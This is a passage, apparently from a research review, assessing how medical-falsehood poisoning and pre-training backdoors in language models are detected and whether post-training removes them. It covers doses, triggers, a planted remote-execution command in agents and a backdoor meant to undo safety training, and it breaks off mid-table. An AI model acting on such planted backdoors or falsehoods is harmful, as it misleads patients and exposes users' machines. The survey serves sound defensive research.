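The checker was wrong on 1 − 0.781 = 0.219 of the passages. If h is the share of all passages that were harmful, the harmful passages it missed made up 0.081h of the total, and the harmless ones it flagged made up 0.225h. Solving 0.081h + 0.225h = 0.219 gives h ≈ 0.715, so about 71% of the passages were harmful and 0.285 of the total were harmless. The checker flagged 0.225 × 0.715 ≈ 0.161 of the total by mistake, which is about 56% of the harmless passages.

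The assumption of a single test set looks sound, because the same calculation gives 71 or 72% harmful passages when applied to the results Alber and colleagues report for two other embedding models and another graph.

Few real uses would involve so many harmful answers. Even the model with a poison rate of 0.001% gave them only about 7% of the time. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 passages at different shares of harmful passages, assuming the checker's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

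| Harmful passages | Harmful and flagged | Harmful and missed | Harmless but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 715 (as tested) | 657 | 58 | 161 | 80% |
| 250 | 230 | 20 | 423 | 35% |
| 70 | 64 | 6 | 525 | 11% |

If 7% of the model's passages were harmful, the checker would flag almost 60% of all passages, and about eight in nine of those flags would be false alarms. The passages it let through would be fairly safe, with about 1.4% of them harmful. The checker could therefore be useful where withholding most answers is acceptable, or where a person has time to read what it flags. It would be of little use in a chatbot, which would have to refuse more than half of its users' questions.

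The F1 of 85.7% is only 2.3 points higher than a program would get by flagging every passage. Such a program would have an F1 of 83.4%, because 71.5% of the passages in the test set are harmful. When the researchers replaced BIOS with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies, F1 was still 81.8%, even though the checker then flagged a calculated 92% of the harmless passages. They rejected UMLS because it contained too few relations other than synonyms. For example, no chain of relations in it linked appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats appendicitis.

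Matching seems to cause few of the false alarms. In a separate test, the researchers took true triplets from the graph and shuffled their parts to make false ones. The program reached an F1 of 99.3%, with no false alarms. Real passages are harder because GPT-4 has to extract the triplets and the graph may not contain every true statement. The supplement gives results labelled "Manual", apparently for triplets that people extracted. These imply a false-alarm rate of only about 22%, so better extraction might help a lot. But they also imply that half the passages were harmful rather than 71%, so the two sets of results can't come from the same passages and the comparison is only suggestive.

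Longer harmless answers would probably be wrongly flagged more often, because a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs could contain dozens of statements. The figures for individual triplets imply that the checker wrongly flagged about 48% of the harmless ones. If one unsupported triplet is enough to flag a passage, and errors are independent, a harmless passage with three triplets would have an 86% chance of being flagged. The measured rate was 56%, which suggests that the test passages yielded few triplets or that errors tended to occur together.

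### Statements a graph cannot judge

A graph built from published papers is out of date as soon as someone publishes a new finding. The checker would flag a correct statement about a new treatment until someone added it to the graph. If Orvantel, the fictional painkiller, is newer than the graph, the program, which looks for the closest concept, might match it to a different painkiller. It could then approve or reject a claim about Orvantel using facts about the other drug.

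Doses don't fit well into triplets either. The triplet "ibuprofen may treat pain" is true however many tablets the passage recommends. Even a system that reads full documents can struggle with doses. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours. The relevant source may give the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight, which matches the claim only for someone who weighs 40 to 80 kg.

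The checker only examines what it extracts from the passage, so it can't detect omissions. A leaflet that correctly lists what Orvantel treats but leaves out the warning about alcohol would pass. Language models used as judges aren't much better at this. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well three of them could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

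Splitting an answer into small statements also removes context. A laboratory value may mean nothing without its reference range, and "A because B" can be wrong even when A and B are both true. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead divided 276 medical answers into 2,524 groups of related clauses. Annotators judged each group both as a general statement and for the particular patient or question. The two judgments differed for 124 groups, or 4.9%. The share judged false fell from 13.6% in general to 10.5% in context, so about 100 of these groups must have been wrong in general but right for the case at hand. On this set, a checker's mistakes from ignoring the patient would therefore mostly be false alarms. The other two dozen groups are more worrying because they were right in general but wrong for the person asking. These numbers are rough, since the annotators agreed only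 moderately on the judgments in context.

### Other automatic checkers

Zhou and colleagues built a graph-based checker, FAITH, that avoids some of these problems. It uses UMLS, which worked poorly for Alber and colleagues, but doesn't require a direct link between two concepts. It finds the shortest path between them and scores how well the relations along it fit the claim, giving less credit to long paths and to paths through very general concepts. If a concept isn't in the graph, FAITH marks the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. This should reduce false alarms, but it also means FAITH doesn't judge false claims about drugs missing from the graph.

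FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the ratings of 20 British clinicians, the highest of any automatic method compared. The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each faulty answer, and FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%. The test covered answers to only 16 questions. FAITH is probably good enough to rank answers by how suspicious they are, but it would miss too many errors to be the only check on answers shown to patients.

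Checking each claim against the medical literature instead of a fixed graph missed most errors in a test by Huang and colleagues. They used 540 medical questions and answers in which clinicians had marked the errors. For each claim, a search program found ten passages among 30.3 million, and a language model decided whether they supported it. With the best search program and GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, the system refuted claims in only 17% of the sentences where clinicians had found an error. Recall rose to 45% when claims with missing or conflicting evidence also counted as errors, much as the BIOS checker treats whatever it can't confirm, but F1 fell from 8.4% to 5.7%. An F1 of 8.4% with a recall of 17% implies a precision of about 6%, which is low largely because errors were rare in these answers.

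On a more balanced subset that clinicians had double-checked, recall was still only 25.6%. Live web search lowered it, and letting GPT-5.4 reason with eight times as many tokens left it unchanged. The same system reached 81% recall on SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from research papers. A checker's results on clear, expert-written claims, or on text from small poisoned models, may therefore be a poor guide to how well it finds subtle errors in a good chatbot's answers. Huang and colleagues also found that only 2% of the passages MedCPT retrieved met all their quality criteria, compared with 14.5% for the best search program. This is another reason to doubt that the nine abstracts in the New York University retrieval test contained much useful evidence.

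Language models that judge answers directly have done better on some narrow questions. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested whether chatbots helped people who said they planned to treat themselves, and GPT-4o's judgments matched physicians' on 94.3% of 1,200 responses. Almost half of the responses were unsafe, which made high precision easier to reach, and on the few borderline ones GPT-4o's F1 was 58.3%. For factual errors, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports 81.9% accuracy for a GPT-based detector. The judgments of a Claude-based detector matched physicians' much less often.

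Judges also differ in whether they are too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four language models were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 answers. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) found that GPT-5.4-nano, a small model used to detect overconfident medical advice, was too strict. It caught all six answers that most of the reviewing physicians considered unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of the safe ones. Because only about 9% of the answers were unsafe, this false-positive rate reduced its precision to 18%. Six unsafe answers are too few to establish perfect recall.

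Requiring two models to agree can reduce false alarms. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of answers about pancreatic cancer, counts a claim as wrong only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reject it after searching the web. An error therefore goes uncounted if either model misses it.

The choice of judge also affects the measured success of a repair. Afrasyab added an instruction telling chatbots not to commit to a diagnosis without enough evidence. The measured reduction in unsafe answers was 24.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, but 13.1 points with Claude Sonnet 5 judging the same answers. When the two judges disagreed, physicians agreed with Claude in every case they could decide. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an automatic judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that is reliable on factual completeness may not be reliable on safety.

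## Ordinary post-training after poisoned pre-training

Unlike an output checker, post-training changes the model itself. Nearly every developer does it, whether or not she suspects poison, because a base model makes a poor assistant. If ordinary post-training also removed planted falsehoods, the harm that Alber and colleagues measured in their base models would matter much less to patients. Their own fine-tuning on medical questions couldn't settle whether it does, and they didn't try preference training. Two other groups poisoned the pre-training data and then ran the later stages with clean data, as a developer unaware of the poison would. Zhang and colleagues planted false comparisons and several backdoors, while a group led by Xinyan Hu and Pingbang Hu planted only a backdoor. Neither group used medical falsehoods.

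### A hundred planted comparisons

Zhang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. In the poisoned models, 0.1% of those tokens were poison. Besides the gibberish backdoor, the researchers planted one that made a model repeat its prompt, one meant to undo safety training, and a set of comparisons, each in separate models. The comparisons most resemble a false medical claim because they needed no trigger.

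The researchers used 50 factual pairs and 50 product pairs. For every factual pair they planted the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. For products, such as HP and Epson printers, they picked the favoured brand at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair and two opposite answers to every question. The researchers put 40 of each pair's questions into the poison as dialogues with the planted answer and kept the other ten for testing.

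The researchers then post-trained the models on clean data. For SFT, they used OpenAssistant, a collection of helpful conversations, and the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments about chatbot answers. They first filtered out the unsafe answers among those preferred in HH-RLHF. They used the same two collections for DPO. They didn't choose either one to correct the comparisons.

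For each test question, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two prepared answers. The planted answer wins if

log p(planted answer | question) − log p(opposite answer | question) > 0

The effect of the poison is the share of pairs on which the poisoned model favours the planted answer, minus the same share for the clean control. For products, a clean model should favour the randomly chosen brand about half the time, so the effect can't go much above 50 percentage points. For facts, the effect could be larger, but only if the clean model usually favours the right answers, and these models were weak. The 7-billion-weight version averaged 51% on eight standard tests, against 63% for the original OLMo model of that size, which was trained on about twenty times as much text.

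After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both facts and products. Zhang and colleagues chart the size of this shift but describe it in the text only as a "consistent bias". For the base models, they give sample answers instead of measurements, including a long argument for HP over Epson. They say most of their attacks are hard to measure in a model that can't yet hold a conversation. That reason is weak for the comparisons, since they could have compared the probabilities that a base model assigns to two given sentences.

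Without a measurement before post-training, we can't tell how much of the bias SFT and DPO removed. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after post-training compared with unpoisoned models. Suppose the model had favored the planted answer in 95% of pairs before SFT and 60% afterwards, against 50% for the clean model. The attack would count as persistent, as it would if the rate had stayed at 95%.

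The measure also differs from a harmful-response rate, because a model can rank the planted answer above its opposite and still seldom write either. The test questions show that the model learned more than exact wording, but they concern the same pairs as the poison, so they don't show that it would use the claim in another task. One published answer hints that it might. After both stages, a 7-billion-weight model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave their areas as 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. Texas is actually more than one and a half times as large, and the model had made up figures to fit the planted claim. The researchers selected this answer as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

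Zhang and colleagues used a very large amount of poisoned data for so few claims. Both sets of pairs seem to have gone into the same models, which would mean about a million poisoned tokens for each comparison. That is about as many as Alber and colleagues' larger model trained on in total at a poison rate of 0.001%. If the average dialogue was 50 tokens long, Zhang and colleagues' models trained on each of the 4,000 poisoned questions about 500 times. It is not very surprising that a modest amount of unrelated post-training failed to cancel the effect.

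Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates, down to one token in a million, but only with the gibberish backdoor. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, and at 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%. The finding that 0.001% is enough therefore applies only to making a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It is unknown how little poison would leave a lasting false comparison.

### The backdoor that safety training overrode

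The attempt to undo safety training used a trigger meant to make a post-trained model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. After SFT and DPO, the researchers tested the models on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, but found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than the clean ones.

The post-training data opposed this behaviour more directly than it opposed the other three planted behaviours. The harmful requests in the poison came from HH-RLHF, and the clean post-training used safe answers from the same collection. Presumably very few post-training examples dealt with the height of Mont Blanc, and none showed a model how to respond to a trigger. Post-training may therefore correct only the behaviours that its data addresses. Tian and Rizoiu's experiment also suggests this, since training on true capitals suppressed the false ones and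 training on other text did not.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. In that case, the backdoor could have failed with little help from safety training. They contrast their result with Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which backdoors survived safety training. Those backdoors, however, came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training.

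The failed backdoor also persisted. When the prompt contained the trigger, the poisoned models often produced rambling text, sometimes with hints of unsafe content, where a clean model gave an ordinary safe reply. A safety classifier didn't rate these answers as more harmful, but the backdoor would count as removed only if the poisoned models behaved like clean ones both with and without the trigger.

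Another group, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), repeated part of this work in *Train Once, Answer All*. They trained an OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens and planted two of the backdoors, gibberish at a poison rate of 0.01% and prompt-repeating at 0.1%. Both triggers worked in this model and had no such effect on a matching model without the poison. To save money, they ran nine other experiments in the same training run, and the ten together altered 1.8% of the data. They checked for interference between the experiments by briefly training a partly trained model on each experiment's data in turn, and found no sign of it. They left out the false comparisons and tested the finished model straight after pre-training, so their replication supports the claim that poison takes hold during pre-training but does not test whether it outlasts post-training.

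### An agent with a planted command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added reinforcement learning to the pipeline and measured the planted behaviour after every stage. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison. They then turned each model into an agent, which carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. The poison linked a trigger to one fixed command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine.

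An answer counted as harmful if it contained that command. A program can search for the command, which makes these answers far easier to judge than bad medical advice. Another language model checked samples of the commands the poisoned models wrote and judged that well over 90% would have worked.

The researchers tested two kinds of trigger in separate models. The common trigger is a type of ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request. The rare trigger is a string that doesn't occur in normal writing, so an attacker would have to get it into the agent's input.

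All the post-training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 150,000 examples, mostly divided between command-line tasks and general questions, plus about 15,000 safety examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks with checkable answers.

To test the models, Hu and colleagues took about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and sampled 32 answers to each. Their main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers was harmful. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. The measure makes small risks look large, though. If every answer to every prompt had the same chance q of being harmful, then

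Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − q)³²

and a q of just 2% would give a Pass@32 of 48%. The single-sample rate, which is the share of all answers that were harmful, is closer to what one user would experience and to the harmful-response rate in the medical experiments. The table gives both measures for the 4-billion-weight model, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and measure | After pre-training | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
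|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, at least one of 32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Common, single sample | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare, at least one of 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare, single sample | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

With the common trigger, about half of the finished agent's answers contained the harmful command. With the rare trigger, 1.8% did, and they all came from about a tenth of the prompts. Roughly 17% of the answers to those prompts were harmful. If the harmful answers had been spread evenly over all the prompts, Pass@32 (the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 32 samples) would have been about 44% instead of 10.5%. A tester who knew the rare trigger but tried it on only a few prompts could easily have missed the problem.

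Clean SFT made the harmful behaviour much more frequent. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had never seen the chat format used in the test, so it could hardly act on what it had learned until SFT taught it the format. A low rate in a base model may therefore only mean that the test doesn't suit base models. Comparing the rates before and after SFT also can't show whether SFT weakened the underlying association, because SFT changed how well the model could respond in the test's format.

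DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed the results, but both were very short. The published settings imply about 11,000 training steps for SFT, 220 for DPO and about 60 for reinforcement learning. For the largest model, DPO took 25 minutes, while pre-training took four and a half days on twice as many processors. And the preference pairs were about safe conversation, which has little to do with which command to write. The small change from 92.0% to 92.7% is good evidence that a light round of clean training on other matters leaves this backdoor in place. A company that ran preference training and reinforcement learning for weeks might get a different result.

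The controls are mostly convincing. Clean models never produced the command, with or without the trigger. After post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so, as in the medical experiment, those tests did not reveal the poison. After reinforcement learning, for example, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models matched the correct command exactly on 11.5% of test tasks, and the clean one did so on 11.9%.

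Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. The prompts with the common trigger asked the agent to set up a computer, and fetching and running a program is a natural step in that job. The researchers excluded tasks of that sort for the rare trigger. The prompts without a trigger were general command-line questions and the rare trigger's own tasks, so it isn't clear how often the first model would write the command when asked for help with a set-up without the trigger.

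### Size, dose and chance

The backdoor was stronger in larger models. This table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers was harmful after the last stage, with the lowest and highest of the three runs in brackets.

| Weights | Common trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
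| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training, and they expect the far larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. The trend with the common trigger is clear enough across the three sizes tested, but three sizes are weak evidence for how models hundreds of times bigger would behave. Zhang and colleagues, who tested five sizes, found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor but saw no clear effect of size for the other backdoors.

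The ranges in the table matter as much as the averages, because runs of the same 1.7-billion-weight model with the same poison rate ended anywhere between 24% and 84%. Pre-training is expensive, so many results in this field rest on one run for each setting, including Alber and colleagues' comparison with a single clean control.

Hu and colleagues also tested lower poison rates. With the rare trigger and 4 billion weights, a single run at 0.1% ended with harmful answers on 20.0% of prompts. The figure was 0.8% at a poison rate of 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is half the lowest rate in the medical experiment. The researchers attribute the higher figure at the lower rate to noise. The 1.4% corresponds to 14 prompts out of 1,000, and about 22 harmful answers among 32,000. This is a very faint effect, but the same tasks without the trigger produced no harmful answers.

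In one additional run, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, and the rare trigger still worked on 20.8% of prompts after reinforcement learning. The three runs in the table with the same model size and trigger averaged only 4.0%, even though they had about ten times as many poisoned documents. Chance differences between runs may be even bigger than those three runs suggest, or their longer training, on 100 billion tokens, may have given clean text more opportunity to weaken the association. One run can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is a reason not to read the other low-rate figures as a dose–response curve.

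### Stated rules and example dialogues

The results above all come from poison that stated the rule linking trigger to command as a known fact, in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also trained models on dialogues in which an assistant followed the rule, keeping the poison rate and post-training the same. In models with 4 billion parameters, the common trigger still worked after post-training in at least one of 32 samples (Pass@32) on 92.7% of prompts with the stated rule and 3.2% with the dialogues. The single-sample rates were 50.9% and 0.1%. With the rare trigger, Pass@32 was 10.5% for the stated rule and 0.0% for the dialogues.

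They offer "one possible explanation". Dialogues may teach the model a pattern of answering a certain kind of input with a certain output. Clean SFT can replace that pattern because it consists of thousands of dialogues with other outputs. Prose may instead teach something like knowledge of what a situation calls for. Clean training teaches the model to use its tools without contradicting that knowledge, and the model then applies it in a chat format it never saw in the poison. The idea draws on earlier work that implanted false facts by training models on documents stating them.

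If this is right, ordinary post-training may not repair medical falsehoods well, because they usually reach the web as statements. Suppose a model has learned from articles that Orvantel, the fictional painkiller, is safe with alcohol. SFT on thousands of careful conversations about other medicines might make the model sound more careful without changing that claim, so it would still repeat the error.

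Hu and colleagues have shown a gap between the two kinds of poison that is too large to be an accident of a few runs, but they have not shown why it arises. They never observed clean training overwriting anything. The 4-billion-weight models that learned from dialogues produced the command on 0.0% of the common trigger's prompts before SFT and 3.3% after it. These models may have learned the behaviour well in the poison's chat formats but failed to transfer it to the new one, which would have left SFT nothing to erase. Testing the base model in the old formats, both before and after SFT, would help to settle this. The prose was also more varied in style than the dialogues, which could account for part of its advantage.

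Zhang and colleagues' results don't fit a simple rule that post-training removes poison written as dialogue. Their poison was all dialogue, in formats different from the one they used for post-training, and three of the four behaviours survived. Gibberish may transfer easily because it is such a crude behaviour. The false comparisons are a mixed case. An answer such as "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson" is both a statement and a response, so a model could learn the claim as well as the habit of giving it.

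If this explanation is right, a few clean examples that contradict the stated rule should weaken the backdoor more than many good examples about other things. Hu and colleagues didn't test this prediction. Tian and Rizoiu's work on capitals supports it for plain facts, at least for direct answers.

### More clean text, during and after the poison

A developer might instead try to dilute the poison by training on much more clean text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether this works for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as developers do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times.

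One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to install the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −log p(next token) and is higher for less predictable text. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a success, and by the end of training the rise was over 200.

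The same held when they planted a different backdoor during fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model that already followed instructions, on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. When the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

Hu and colleagues' planted command was harder to establish. In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never produced it. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold. They measured a very simple behaviour before post-training, whereas Hu and colleagues wanted an exact command from a model that had been through three further stages. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

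Clean text that comes after the poison has more effect. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German when it met a trigger. Once this worked almost every time, they continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The trigger slowly became less effective. The speed of this decline varied with how the poison had been spread through the earlier training, but the researchers draw no conclusions about the cause because they compared only three mixtures.

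In a related test they gave the model five batches of pure poison near the end of its original training run and then finished the run on clean data, which took roughly another thousand steps. The success rate fell about in line with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, t:

success rate ≈ a − b log t

On such a curve, the first hundred steps remove a lot of the trigger's effect, and progress then slows. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 removes only as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The trigger still worked some of the time when the run ended.

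Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it, but they soon stopped doing so, while the real trigger kept working. This would have made the backdoor harder for a tester to find by happening to try a similar string.

Souly and colleagues conclude that continued clean training "may eventually remove backdoors in certain settings", but they are more hesitant about post-training. In an appendix, they report that their own pre-training attacks did not persist through post-training, in experiments they describe as using smaller models and SFT. However, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor lasted through SFT and DPO. Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive and say they haven't assessed how likely backdoors are to survive realistic safety training.

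Bordt and Pawelczyk also tested forgetting without triggers. Early in their training run, they inserted the answers to benchmark questions, and later they checked how much these still raised the model's scores. Much of the advantage faded as training went on. After further training on about 100 tokens per weight, a significant effect remained for questions that the model had seen 144 times and for the least repeated questions, but not for those in between. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that differences between the groups of questions explain this pattern, which weakens the evidence that heavy repetition may leave a lasting effect. The inserted answers were also correct. False ones might fade faster, because later text would contradict some of them.

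### From triggers to false facts

Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study with Souly's group, says the study examined "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A false medical belief differs from these backdoors, and in two ways it should be easier to remove.

A great deal of true text contradicts a false claim about a well-studied disease. Whether a model learns the claim therefore probably depends more on the balance between true and false text than on the number of false documents, as *Diagnosing our datasets* found for unsupported medical claims. Souly and colleagues found that for backdoors the number of poisoned documents matters more. Both findings can be right, because nothing on the web contradicts the link between a strange string and a burst of gibberish, so a model can learn that link from a few hundred documents however much other text it is trained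 on.

Post-training also has more chances to correct a false belief than a triggered behaviour. Clean training examples almost never contain the trigger, so training rarely penalises the behaviour that follows it. A false belief about a common drug affects answers to ordinary questions, so testers can find it by asking about the drug, and any good training example on the subject helps correct it. For both reasons, Hu and colleagues' 92.7% can't be used to estimate how often a planted medical claim would survive. They say that they planted a fixed string and that behaviours that can't be reduced to one may not last as well.

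Zhang and colleagues' comparisons are the more direct evidence, and they show that even a claim about Mount Everest can leave a bias after SFT and DPO if the dose of poisoned data is large enough. A much smaller dose might be enough for obscure subjects. If only a few web pages discuss the drug Orvantel and no post-training example mentions it, the training data contradict a false claim about it hardly more than they contradict a backdoor trigger. The backdoor experiments are then probably a fair guide, and they give a developer little reason to expect ordinary post-training to correct the error.

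## False facts planted by further training and tested with instructions to reconsider

Findings about backdoors may not apply to false medical beliefs, and planting a false belief during pre-training is expensive. A cheaper method is to train a finished model further on text that states a falsehood, then test how hard the falsehood is to remove. Researchers have examined the internals of such models to find the source of the error, and have also instructed the models to doubt what they had learned. These instructions are easy to add, and they reduce errors when the false claim is in the user's question, but they help much less when the claim is in the model's weights.

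### Measuring a preference for the false answer

Churina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights for about 12,000 steps of 1,024 tokens, or about 12 million tokens. Each training passage gave either the right answer to a question about one of 52 well-known facts or a believable wrong answer, which was always the same for a given question. They measured a model's preference for the true answer as log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question).

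Suppose the question is which animal runs fastest, and a model gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.60 and "tiger" 0.02. "Cheetah" is 30 times as probable, so the measure is log 0.60 − log 0.02 = log 30 ≈ 3.40. If training on false text changed the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.55, the measure would fall to about −2.40, and a negative value means that the false answer is more probable. In one of the real models, with 3 billion weights, the measure for this question was about 4.5 early in the training, or 90 to 1 in favour of the cheetah. By the end it was about −11.5, or roughly 100,000 to 1 in favour of the tiger.

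The measure can show damage before the model's answers change. A model whose preference has dropped from 30:1 to 2:1 will still usually name the right animal. But the measure ignores every other possible answer. A model that gave the two animals probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.00002 would also score 3.40, although it would almost always write something else. Long answers also tend to get lower probabilities than short ones, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Comparing the same pair of answers before and after training avoids most of this length problem.

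The models gave the planted answer in 5–9% of their written answers when a tenth of the passages were false, 27–33% when half were, and more than 55% when nine tenths or more were. The largest model had the highest share, about 64%. The paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 55% for the whole range from half to all, which contradicts the paper's results for half. At every level, typically between a quarter and a third of the answers were unclear.

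The added text covered only the 52 facts, so these shares are not poison rates. In the run with a tenth false, the false passages came to about 1.2 million tokens. Spread through a collection as large as Olmo 3's pre-training text, they would make up 0.00002% of it, a fiftieth of the lowest rate in the New York University experiment. That comparison is misleading, because here the false text came last, in a block with no other subjects mixed in. The ratio of false to true text about a particular fact is more useful.

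Churina and colleagues report that common, concrete facts shifted further than specialised or dated ones. One might expect the reverse, since less earlier training supports obscure facts. But all 52 facts they tested were well established, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would treat a drug that only a few web pages mention.

The switch to the false answer tended to come suddenly. When the model trained only on false passages, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. The paper equates this to 100,000 tokens, but at the stated batch size it is about a million. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the share of right answers fell as it had in English, but more of the wrong answers were unclear and fewer gave the planted falsehood. Someone testing the model in another language could therefore notice that something was wrong without discovering which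 falsehood it had learned.

The paper also attributes a loss of general common sense to the false text, but its own control experiment puts this in doubt. The 3-billion-weight model's score on HellaSwag fell from 0.53 to an average of 0.37–0.41, depending on the share of false passages. A model of the same size that trained only on true passages ended 0.15–0.17 below its starting score. If both results use the same scale, narrow training alone explains the loss. As with Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals, a developer could tell from a benchmark score that the model had changed, but not that it had learned anything false.

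### Copying internal states from a clean model

A language model processes its input in layers, of which the 3-billion-weight Qwen model has 36. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. After the final layer, the state of the last token determines the probabilities for the next one. Activation patching copies one of these states from a clean model into a poisoned one, to see whether that is enough to bring back the right answer. Churina and colleagues did it in these steps:

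1. Give the clean model a question, and save the hidden state of the question's last token after one chosen layer.
2. Give the poisoned model the same question. At the same layer, replace its state for the last token with the saved one.
3. Run the poisoned model's remaining layers as usual, and compute its preference between the true and the false answer.
4. Repeat this for each layer in turn.

They counted an answer as rescued if the poisoned model preferred the false answer without the copied state but not with it. At best, patching rescued 56.8% of flipped answers. It worked best in the upper part of the network, around layers 29–36 of the 3-billion-parameter model and 19–24 of the smallest one. Replacing three neighbouring layers was generally no better than replacing the best single layer. Patching helped less the more strongly the model preferred the false answer (correlation −0.74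 in the larger of these two models).

Churina and colleagues infer that the error arises late in the network, perhaps after earlier layers have retrieved the right answer. They converted each layer's state directly into scores for words, and for the cheetah question the poisoned model still favoured "cheetah" until about layer 28. If that were typical, a model trained on false text would still contain the correct fact, and a repair would only need to make the model use it.

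The evidence for this is thin, however. Across all 52 questions, the middle layers on average favoured neither answer. The method also gave "cheetah" a large lead before the first layer, where the last token's state contains no information about the rest of the question, so at least some of the apparent early knowledge must come from the method itself. Patching worked best near the top, as expected, because a state copied from one of the last layers is already close to the clean model's finished answer and can restore that answer wherever the fact is stored.

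Patching isn't a practical repair because it leaves the poisoned weights unchanged and has to be repeated for every question, with a clean model answering the same question alongside. A developer who has a clean model can just use it. In this experiment, that would be the version from before the extra training. Patching can help researchers find where an error appears, and Churina and colleagues recommend watching internal states while a model is being updated. They did not test a correction that works without the clean model.

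### Planting a fact with synthetic documents

Churina and colleagues used small models and didn't tell them to reconsider. Slocum and colleagues gave that instruction to a much larger model, Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights and had already been through post-training. To plant the false facts, they adapted synthetic document fine-tuning, a method from earlier work by Rowan Wang, one of the group, and others. Researchers using this method train a model on a large set of machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each false fact, the group mixed 40,000 such documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They were testing this as a way for developers to control what a model believes for safety purposes, rather than as an attack, and they wanted to know whether the model would really believe the claim or merely repeat it.

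This is an extreme amount of training text for a single claim. The documents also agreed with one another and gave supporting details, such as a reason the claim might be true. An attacker's pages would have to compete with the rest of the web, and later training might weaken their effect. The results therefore show how firm a planted belief can become under favourable conditions, and a typical one may be less firm.

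The researchers planted 24 false facts of four kinds, which differ in how much the model's earlier training contradicts them.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Conflict with what the model already learned |
|---|---|---|
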